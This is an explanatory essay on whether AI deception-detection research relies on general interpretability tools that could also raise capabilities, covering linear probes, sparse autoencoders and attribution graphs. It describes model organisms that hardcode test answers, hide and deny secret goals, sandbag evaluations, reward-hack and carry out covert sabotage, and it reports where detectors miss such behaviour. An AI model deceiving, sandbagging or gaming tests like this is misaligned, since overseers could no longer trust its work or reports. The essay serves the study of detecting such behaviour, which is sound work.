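# How far deception detection depends on general-purpose interpretability tools

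## The claim that deception detection has little spillover, and the objection to it

Deception detection is AI safety research that tries to establish whether an AI model is misleading its users or testers, either in a particular reply or about its goals. Its supporters often recommend it as a way to make AI safer without making it more capable. Critics object that much of this work relies on general-purpose interpretability tools (methods for finding out what happens inside a model), which developers can also use to build better models. The strength of this objection depends on how far deception detection relies on those tools and how much of their contribution to AI capabilities should count against it.

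### Activations, features and access

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that performs a long series of arithmetic operations. The numerical settings for these operations, called weights, come from training on text. Developers design the training process without needing to understand the mechanisms it produces, and in almost all cases they don't understand them, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Text enters the network as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that the model computes at a given layer for a given token. In "they sat on the river bank", the activation for "bank" at the first layer may reflect little more than the word itself, while its activations at some later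 layers will also reflect "river", and so which sense of "bank" the writer meant.

Raw activations are hard for people to interpret, so interpretability researchers search them for features, which are directions or units that correspond to a recognisable concept. Some early work looked at single neurons, the individual entries in the list, and found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A direction combines many entries, each with its own weight. If *h* is the activation and *v* is a direction of length one, the sum *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*h*ₙ measures how strongly the feature is present. For example, a feature for French would score high on a French sentence and near zero on an English one.

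Researchers can approach this search in two ways. In what Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering, they break the network into parts and then work out what each part does. Their tools include sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and attribution graphs, which trace how features influenced one another on a single prompt. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start from a concept such as deception and look for whatever in the network tracks it, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from activations to detect one property.

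All of this requires white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals. A researcher can get this by downloading a model with published weights and recording its activations while it answers. Using a chatbot on a company's website gives only black-box access, meaning access to inputs and outputs. Developers of the most capable models mostly keep the weights private, so outside researchers need the developer's cooperation to study those models' internals.

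### A deceptive reply and a hidden objective

Detecting a lie and uncovering a secret aim are different tasks, and the tools have to do different things for each. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by the Deception Team at the safety research organisation FAR.AI (2026), defines a lie detector as any method that takes a statement and classifies whether it is a lie for the model in question. The qualifier "for the model in question" matters because a model that repeats an error from its training data is wrong but not lying. Some projects in Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, a survey of current research, include intent in the definition of a lie, while others require only that the model state something it believes to be false.

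To produce an example of a deceptive reply, the FAR.AI team built a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known flaw. Given a simple programming problem and one test case, this model hardcodes the answer to that test and adds a dubious argument for not solving the general problem. A weak monitoring model accepted the solution even after the researchers had warned it to look for hardcoding.

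An auditor looking for a hidden objective has no suspect statement to examine and may not know whether anything is wrong. Another of the FAR.AI model organisms always uses the word "incidentally" in its answers to physics questions, and convincingly denies having this goal unless the questioner supplies a password. A patient reader of its physics answers might still spot the habit. But the FAR.AI team argue that if a model has a secret goal and always denies it, its outputs may contain no evidence for a black-box monitor to find.

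Their case for examining a model's internals rests on the conjecture that strategic deception requires representations a researcher could in principle read. A model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But to deceive only when nobody will catch it, or to invent plausible excuses, it probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is concealing the truth. Someone judging replies for deception knows in advance which concept to search for. A tool that lists whatever features are present is more useful to an auditor, who often doesn't know what to search for and might not think of a concept like "incidentally".

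### Why the effect on capabilities matters

The wish for safety research that does not advance capabilities goes back to an idea about the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that the world probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what sequence. He proposed a policy of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For instance, vaccines, protective gear and sensors should get ahead of biological weapons. Under this policy, a development that advances attack and defence equally is usually neutral for security.

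Bostrom thought superintelligence was worth having early, because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help with other risks, and he did not include AI among the technologies to slow. Later writers applied the principle more widely. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues (2022) used low-emission energy as their model and proposed that policymakers consider the relative timing of innovations across a portfolio of technologies.

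Safety researchers have since applied the principle to AI itself. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask how a project changes the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks. A project can improve a model's score on a safety measure and nothing else, or it can make the model more capable overall, which raises the safety score too. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the general improvement a capabilities externality. They regard its effect on safety as mixed, because a more capable model can avoid more failures but can also do more damage. They want a project's safety gain to be large relative to its capabilities gain, and they advise more cautious researchers to keep the capabilities gain close to zero. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, calls the same relative advance differential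 safety progress.

Capability spillover, a somewhat broader notion, is the contribution that safety research makes to building more capable or cheaper models, including when another team applies the research. Governments also have a stake in it. According to Singapore AISI's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Singapore organised an international meeting in May 2026 to drive investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with advancing capabilities. Safety research that advanced capabilities would partly defeat that purpose.

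### The low-spillover argument

The case for deception detection as low-spillover research has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Deception detection aims at a safety property: whether a model is honest with the people who rely on it.
2. Its product is a finding of the form "this model is deceiving", which tells nobody how to build a model that reasons better, learns from less data or runs more cheaply.
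3. Research that improves safety and leaves capabilities where they were shifts the balance towards safety.
4. Therefore deception detection shifts the balance towards safety.

Hendrycks and Woodside (2022), in the fifth post of their *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, defend aiming for honesty rather than truthfulness. A truthful model has to be right about the world, so one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate, which is a gain in capability. They prefer honesty because it only requires a model to say what it holds to be true. They take a similar view of research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. They consider trojan attacks too specific to be useful elsewhere and think that defences serve safety.

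*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and adjusting concepts such as honesty inside a model, supports the claim about findings. Its appendix contains a questionnaire on whether the work advances general capabilities. The authors answered that they were only nudging the behaviour of a fixed underlying model, not improving it in any broad way. A detector that only reads activations interferes with the model even less.

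Still, a finding of deception may help advance capabilities more than the argument assumes. Hendrycks and Woodside concede that lie detection "could uncover hidden knowledge in models", and that someone might use this knowledge to draw out more advanced abilities. They suggest working on a model's concept of truth instead of querying what it knows. The FAR.AI team hope that developers will try a training method, test the resulting model for deception, and adjust the method, and those developers would learn something about training. It is arguable how far such lessons reach, since developers who find that a method produces models that lie have a reason to change it, but have hardly learned how to make a model more capable.

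### The objection from shared tools

A critic can grant all of that and locate the spillover elsewhere.

1. To find out that a model is deceiving, researchers need tools for reading its internals, along with people who can use them and, for the models that matter most, access to frontier systems.
2. The tools are not specific to deception. A method that finds a feature for lying can also find features for arithmetic or computer code.
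3. People who understand how a model works are better placed to improve it.
4. Deception research helps to pay for the shared tools, improve them or spread them.
5. Therefore deception research contributes to capabilities through its tools, even if its findings contribute nothing.

Interpretability researchers openly state several purposes for their work. The goals Sharkey and colleagues set for the field include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, and also improving training and inference (running a finished model). *Intentional design* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further on training. The company wants to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data.

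Whether understanding a model helps people improve it is more contested. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), a forum post that collected opinions from safety researchers, raises the worry that an interpretability tool's value for capabilities is probably proportional to its value for alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. One contributor, who signed as Lucius, estimated that proper deception detection may need an understanding deep enough to write by hand, in the programming language C, a language model that performs about as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. He expected that anyone who understood networks that well would also see how to make them much better. A commenter compared the situation to quantum mechanics, which does not divide neatly into one branch for bombs and another for reactors.

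Others in the same discussion doubted the link. One replied that many people are already trying hard to get more out of training and find it difficult, so researchers who are not trying will seldom succeed by accident. Nuclear fission was offered as a counterexample, because physicists who were not working on weapons made them possible. Stephen Casper, a researcher consulted for the post, objected to treating mechanistic interpretability as a single thing, because different methods seem likely to have very different consequences for safety and for risky capabilities. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, considered indirect effects too hard to track. He proposed the narrower test of whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher in a way that does not depend on understanding models better.

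The objection assumes that deception research funds, improves or spreads interpretability tools, though critics seldom state this premise. If the tools would have been just as good and as widely used without deception research, that research is not responsible for their effect on capabilities. A safety project's marginal spillover is the part of the effect that would not have happened, or would have come later, without the project. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a technique's effect on both a safety score and a capability score, but this method cannot identify marginal spillover. A detector that only reads activations would pass the test easily, and any help it gave to capabilities would appear later, in somebody else's model.

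### Using a tool, improving it, and training people

How a project depends on shared tools affects what it could add to capabilities. The lightest dependence is to use a tool that already exists. Apollo Research (2024), an organisation that studies AI deception, reported in an update on its first 18 months that it was applying existing white-box methods to detect deception in language models. A team that does this adds a detector, a dataset or a result about deception. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend something similar for capabilities in general, because they think safety researchers can let the rest of the field develop capabilities and then use them. However, using a tool is not always clearly separate from improving it. A commenter in the publishing discussion quoted a writer who held that "technology becomes good because it is used", through thousands of small corrections and additions.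 On that view, even a team that only uses an existing tool may improve it slightly.

For other projects, the existing tools are not good enough. Apollo Research was also developing a new interpretability method that it hoped would overcome problems with earlier ones, as it had planned from the start. Its founding announcement (2023) named detecting deception as the most tractable step towards preventing many catastrophes, and Apollo described its work on superposition the same summer. Superposition is the tendency of networks to pack more features into an activation than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. A solution would help anyone who wants to read a network, whatever their reason, but how much it would help a developer depends on the solution. The publishing post suggests that a sparse coding scheme, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, is less likely to advance capabilities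 than a fundamental insight into how transformers, the standard architecture for language models, store features throughout the network.

People and access are harder to confine to one purpose. The recruitment notice *Apollo Research is hiring evals and interpretability* describes fundamental interpretability research that the organisation then uses to audit real-world models, and such research trains the people who do it. An academic who commented on the publishing post observed that the people with the skills for mechanistic interpretability overlap heavily with those who can do capabilities work. He saw this as a reason to recruit them, because they would publish something either way and he preferred that it be interpretability. The same overlap means that a trained auditor can move to a team that builds models. Likewise, a system that gives auditors the access to record a frontier model's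 activations can also help engineers who want to know why the model fails at a task.

Organisations can limit some of this by controlling what they release. Apollo Research's *Our norms* starts every new project at the most restrictive level of secrecy and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to lower it. Such a policy can keep a method or dataset from circulating, but it does much less to stop skills from spreading when researchers change jobs.

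## Linear probes: deception detectors that need few shared tools

A linear probe is among the easiest white-box deception detectors to build. It needs a model's activations, a set of labelled replies and a standard statistical method, but no sparse autoencoder, attribution graph or feature labels. Probes are older than the search for deception in language models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trace them to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used them to find out what information each layer of a network holds.

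### From labelled replies to an alarm

A team that wants a deception probe for a particular model can build one in five steps.

1. The team collects replies and labels each one honest (*y* = 0) or deceptive (*y* = 1).
2. It runs each reply through the model and records the activation *h* at one layer, often near the middle, for every token of the reply.
3. It fits the formula *p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *p* is the estimated probability of deception. Here *w* is a list of weights as long as the activation, *b* is a single number, and sigmoid(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting *w* and *b* to make the average of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] small, which penalises confident mistakes most.
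4. To score a new reply, the team averages *w*·*h* + *b* over the reply's tokens.
5. It scores a fresh set of honest replies and puts the alarm threshold at the value that only 1% of them exceed.

If an activation had two entries, *h* = (2, −1), and the probe had *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and *p* would be about 0.82. A probe for a real activation with 5,000 entries has 5,001 adjustable numbers.

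Even a 1% false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who check the alarms. Suppose a model writes a million replies a day, 100 of them deceptive, and the probe catches 90 of those. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest replies, which is 9,999, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. To make half the alarms real, the team would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 11,000. Some reviews are far larger. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) mentions an Anthropic investigation of security incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. At 1%, a set of that size would produce about 4.8 million false alarms if nearly all the transcripts were innocent.

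Researchers often report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful when deception is rare.

### Probes often learn one kind of lie

Much of the current work starts from a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier paper's method. Goldowsky-Dill's team gave a model the same factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They trained the probe to identify which instruction had preceded the statement. They left out the last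 five tokens, so the training data included "The blue whale is the…" but not the ending that would make the sentence true or false. Because the words were identical, the probe had to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on more elaborate deception. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an illegal tip and then has to report to its manager. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation, a behavior known as sandbagging. Although the probe was trained on simple facts, it reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests like these. But it sometimes flagged honest replies as deceptive, and a follow-up study by other researchers found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

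When Natarajan and colleagues applied the same default instructions to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, the results were much worse. AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten test sets and was 0.518 on sandbagging. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models into contradicting what they say under neutral questioning, it was 0.374, so the probe usually ranked the honest reply as the more deceptive one. Across 2,000 probes the team trained, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer for 2.7%.

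Better wording helped a little. The best all-round probe averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but this overstates the method's performance because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its score. Probes trained on examples from the test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations evidently contained the information, but it was hard to find without examples of the same kind of lie.

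*Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, found the same weakness across a wider range of lies. It varies the model's reason for lying and what the lie is about, and existing detectors did worst on lies that can't be recognised from the transcript alone. To find out what would help, Moustafa, Feser and Mai's *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained seven types of probe with additional examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tested them on four parts of the benchmark. On Mistral Small 3.1, a simple linear probe scored 0.84 when the model was trying to convince a user of something false about itself, but 0.13 when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous.

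A score that far below 0.5 means the probe had detected a real pattern but ranked honest responses as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its output would have fixed this test, but a monitoring team would have to know in advance which lies needed reversing. Neither more elaborate probes nor sparse autoencoder features consistently improved the results, and training on all three kinds of lie together was never the best option. Moustafa and colleagues tried only two layers and did not do full significance testing, so the rankings among their methods are tentative. But the failure to transfer is too large to be explained by noise, and Kretschmar and colleagues had reported a score of 0.12 for another model on the same task.

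Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the part of a probe's signal that transfers to other kinds of deception. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B, and it scored 0.706 on a trading report and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then split the training activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. By trying components one at a time against labelled examples of the target deception, they found sets of 8 to 15 that raised the scores to 0.929 on the trading report and 0.832 on sandbagging, with the probe still trained only on role-play.

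That search needs labels that a monitoring team would lack, so Yoo and Skapars also tried a method without them. A language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference should carry over to new situations. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on the trading report but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Probe research rarely borrows from feature labelling as this method does, and even here the selection didn't require a sparse autoencoder.

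### More data, and lies that leave no trace in the text

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, addressed poor transfer more directly by collecting far more examples. Their dataset, from FAR.AI, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" followed by a truthful or untruthful yes or no. The label marks statements that the model believes to be false. In nearly all the training examples, the truth is clear from the transcript itself or from common knowledge.

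They tested the probes on agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a harmful or unrequested one as well. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest language-model monitor reading the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open model. But these text monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, and the researchers set the thresholds on the test data, which is easier than setting them in advance.

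The simplest probes did nearly as well as the elaborate ones on most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, however, they scored 0.89, while two designs that combine information from many layers and tokens scored 0.98. Hollinsworth and colleagues adapted one of those designs from work at Goodfire, so probe research does draw on general interpretability research when it moves beyond linear probes.

They also tested lies that no reader could detect from the text. They used eight model organisms, each with a hidden goal and a habit of denying it, and compared true denials with false ones. An earlier study by Cooney and colleagues, who had built seven of the eight, found probes ineffective in this setting. The new probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the organisms. But a much simpler method compares how likely the model is to admit or deny having answered untruthfully. It needs only the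 model's output probabilities, not its activations, and its median score was almost the same as that of the most elaborate probe (0.913 against 0.908).

One organism steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate when the system prompt described the user as a business customer, but caught 2% when it described the user as being on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who never triggers the relevant persona may therefore get no warning from the probe, even if the model misbehaves in other contexts.

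### Reward hacking, misuse and cost

Reward hacking means earning a reward in training or testing without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer key. Probes are better suited to detecting reward hacking than rare deception because reward hacking is common. Goodfire found it in 50 to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three benchmarks. If half of a million runs involved hacking, a probe that caught 90% of cases with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 450,000 correct alarms and only 5,000 false ones.

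Goodfire used an even simpler method than fitting a logistic formula. The researchers subtracted the average activation on one class of simple synthetic code examples from the average on the other. To see what the resulting direction represented, they searched internet text for the passages that scored highest on it. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test. According to Goodfire, the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning.

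The best public evidence on cost comes from detecting misuse rather than deception. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect users asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs in its products. Checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of serving it. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, and the team's chosen design achieved accuracy comparable to a language-model classifier's at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for doubtful ones produced slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

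The basic linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. If 100 tokens in a prompt of 100,000 each score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01. Probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text avoid this dilution, and the chosen one missed 3% of these attacks. Disguised attacks remained a problem for every method. The chosen probe missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, and Flash missed 21%.

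### What a probe needs

The requirements for a deception probe are modest, and only some of them are shared with other interpretability work.

- It needs activations, and therefore white-box access, but it does not have to be connected to the live system. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, found that replaying the exact text through the model worked almost as well as using the live record. Even monitors trained on a paraphrased or reformatted version recovered most of the signal, and the original beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. They studied small trainable add-ons to the model, though, which can read more than a linear probe can.
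- It needs labelled examples, but sometimes very few. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained honesty probes on 1 to 10 dishonest replies. Using 340 honest replies alongside them, instead of an equally small number, raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.055.
- It needs model organisms if the aim is to detect lies about goals or beliefs that the transcript doesn't reveal. Other auditing methods can use the same organisms, but their flaws are specific to safety research.
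- For use in a product, it needs engineers who can run it inside the serving system. When Kramár and colleagues trained directly on very long prompts, the cost of training rose 22-fold, because the recorded activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

Of the items on this list, only activations and serving software help with almost any study of a model. The labels and model organisms take up much of the effort and are mostly useful only for deception work.

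### Whether general tools could supply the missing labels

A probe learns whatever distinction its training labels draw, and possibly no one can confidently label examples of strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To apply that label, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to interpreting a dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play. The dog may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. A model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase may likewise be responding to the phrase without trying to cause a false belief.

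Role-play makes the labels more doubtful. One MASK scenario casts the model as a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, as the scenario encouraged, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. Prompts can also change what a model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They concluded that Gemini was probably reporting an altered belief, so a detector that did not flag the claim would have been correct.

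Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and think none is enough alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues label knowing falsehoods, which avoids having to establish the model's intent but still requires establishing what it believes. Labels based on a model's written reasoning miss any deception that the model doesn't write down. Training a belief into a model organism helps only if the model actually acquires the belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues seem to have had this problem with an organism trained to underperform in mathematics and deny it. Their probe scored 0.63 on its denials, but 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, so the model may not have "known" about its goal until then.

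If general interpretability tools could settle what a model believes and intends, probes would depend on them at an earlier stage. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, doubt that more interpretability results would be enough. These tools describe mechanisms, whereas "deceiving" describes a system in terms of beliefs and aims, and there may be no single internal variable that corresponds to it. A chess program can "know" that one move is better than another through the workings of its whole search, without storing that fact anywhere a researcher could read it. A feature labelled "deception" would have the same problem, since checking the label would require known cases of deception.

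General tools can still add evidence in disputed cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues supported their reading of the mathematics organism with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Smith and colleagues cite an investigation in which an apparently complex behaviour turned out to have a simple trigger. Such work could make labels more trustworthy, but Smith and colleagues put at least as much weight on behavioural experiments, such as changing one detail of a situation and seeing whether the model's story changes. The labelling problem is therefore a stronger reason to distrust deception probes than to think they need general tools.

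### What probes could do for capabilities

A finished deception probe is of little use for making a model more capable. It is a few thousand numbers that fit one layer of one model, and it returns a score. A developer who knows which direction reveals deception may still not know how to change the behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports cases in which detection and control did not go together. Hendrycks and Woodside thought lie detection might uncover hidden knowledge, but the model would already have that knowledge.

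The technique has more uses than any particular probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim used the same methods to filter spam email, and a company could use them to sort requests, moderate content or decide which questions to send to a more expensive model. These uses make an AI service cheaper to run without making the model better at reasoning. The technique could also speed up deployment, because a company that won't release a powerful model without monitoring has one less reason to wait when monitoring costs almost nothing.

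Deception research is only partly responsible for these savings. Probes existed before it, and the Gemini team developed its designs to stop misuse. General AI has also helped safety research. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them, to generate and test about 2,500 probe designs. Reward-hacking probes could improve capabilities more directly, since Goodfire suggests using the probes' alarms to find and repair faulty training tasks.

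## Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A linear probe can find only what someone has labelled, so it is little help to an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and attribution graphs don't need labels. The objection from shared tools applies to these two methods more than to probes, but only if deception research needs these methods.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

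An SAE is a small network that learns from a large collection of activations, usually all from the same layer of the same model. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a list *f* of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activation as closely as it can. In a common design the two steps are:

*f* = JumpReLU(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Df* + *c*

Here *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation, and the SAE learns the tables of numbers *E* and *D* and the lists of numbers *b* and *c*. JumpReLU sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The columns of *D* are the directions that make up the dictionary. A dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has numbers, so that each concept can have its own direction even where the network represents several concepts in the same space.

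Training adjusts the SAE to make this loss small, on average, over the whole collection:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first part of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds a fixed penalty, λ, for every active feature. Without that penalty, the SAE could reconstruct each activation from hundreds of features that mean nothing individually.

A toy example shows the trade-off. Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features: "French", with direction (1, 0), "cooking", with direction (0, 1), and "French cooking", with direction (0.6, 0.8). A French recipe produces the activation (3.2, 4.1). If the encoder uses the same three directions, with *b* and *c* at zero, the raw strengths are 3.2, 4.1 and 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.8 × 4.1 = 5.2. With every threshold at 4.5, only "French cooking" stays active. The decoder returns 5.2 ×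 (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16), which leaves a difference of (0.08, −0.06) from the original and a squared error of 0.01.

"French" at 3.2 and "cooking" at 4.1 would together rebuild the activation exactly, but using two features doubles the sparsity penalty. At λ = 0.1, the single feature has a loss of 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 and the pair has a loss of 0.2, so training favours the single feature. At λ = 0.001, the losses are 0.011 and 0.002, so training favours the pair. The researcher's choice of λ therefore determines which features represent the same activation.

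In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover, so a "French" feature may not activate on a French text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature for U.S. cities other than New York and Los Angeles. An auditor monitoring a general "lying" feature could likewise miss lies about money if the dictionary also contained a feature for financial fraud.

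### What a dictionary costs

The compute needed for an SAE depends on the number of features, the number of training tokens and the size of the model, and these factors multiply. An SAE with 131,000 features for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where activations have 3,584 entries, has about 940 million adjustable numbers, compared with 3,585 for a linear probe on the same layer. By the usual rule of six operations per adjustable number per token, training the SAE on 3 billion tokens would take about nine hours on one H100, a standard Nvidia AI chip, at half its peak speed. Running Gemma to record the activations would take longer.

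Attribution graphs need a larger dictionary that covers every layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 H100 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 2 million features, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model, they used up to 30 million features and about 16 billion tokens. That is six times the features and over five times the tokens of the larger Gemma estimate, so even if Haiku were no bigger than the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the run would have taken around 120,000 H100 hours, or about $370,000 at an assumed $3 an hour.

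A developer that releases a new model has to repeat most of this work. A dictionary describes the activations of one model, and its directions have no meaning in another, so researchers must record new activations, train new features and label them. A modified version of an old model may need less work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that briefly retraining existing SAEs to work on chat conversations did about as well as training new ones. Researchers who study open models can often skip this work because others have already published dictionaries for those models.

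### From features to an attribution graph

An SAE lists the features in an activation but doesn't show how the model computed them. In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process the information at each token using neurons. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using sparse features in between. Ameisen and colleagues build a graph for a single prompt as follows.

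1. They train a cross-layer transcoder on the model. At layer *k* it reads the residual stream *x*ₖ and computes feature strengths *a*ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ*x*ₖ). It then predicts the MLP output from the features at that layer and all earlier ones: *ŷ*ₖ = *D*₁ₖ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₖ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₖₖ*a*ₖ. The loss adds up the squared errors over all layers, plus a penalty of λ tanh(*s*ᵢ*a*ᵢ) for each feature, where *s*ᵢ grows with the length of the feature's decoder directions. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features.
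2. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and run the prompt. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, they add back the missing part as an "error node", which has an effect on later features but no explanation.
3. They freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the divisors that the model uses to keep its activations to a standard size. Both stay at the values they had in the original model on that prompt.
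4. They compute the influence of each feature on each later one, as the first feature's strength times the weight of all the paths that connect the two.
5. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections that contribute most to the output.

With the MLP layers replaced and the rest frozen, the input to any feature is a sum of separate contributions. In an ordinary network, the effect of one feature depends on what all the others are doing, so no feature has a definite share of the result. Suppose the model is completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A "Dallas" feature with a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 into "Texas" contributes 2. A "state" feature with a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.6, and an error node contributes −0.1. "Texas" then receives 2.5, 80% of it from "Dallas".

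An attribution graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. Pruning usually removes nine in ten nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups. Anyone can try this on popular open models with the library described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

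An attribution graph describes a substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Without error nodes, the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer test model gave the same next token as the original on half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. Researchers check a graph by suppressing a group of features in the original model and seeing whether later features and the answer change as predicted. Across pairs of features, the predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and got worse in later layers.

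### When a graph explains an answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For the Dallas prompt, they found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", as well as a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model computed.

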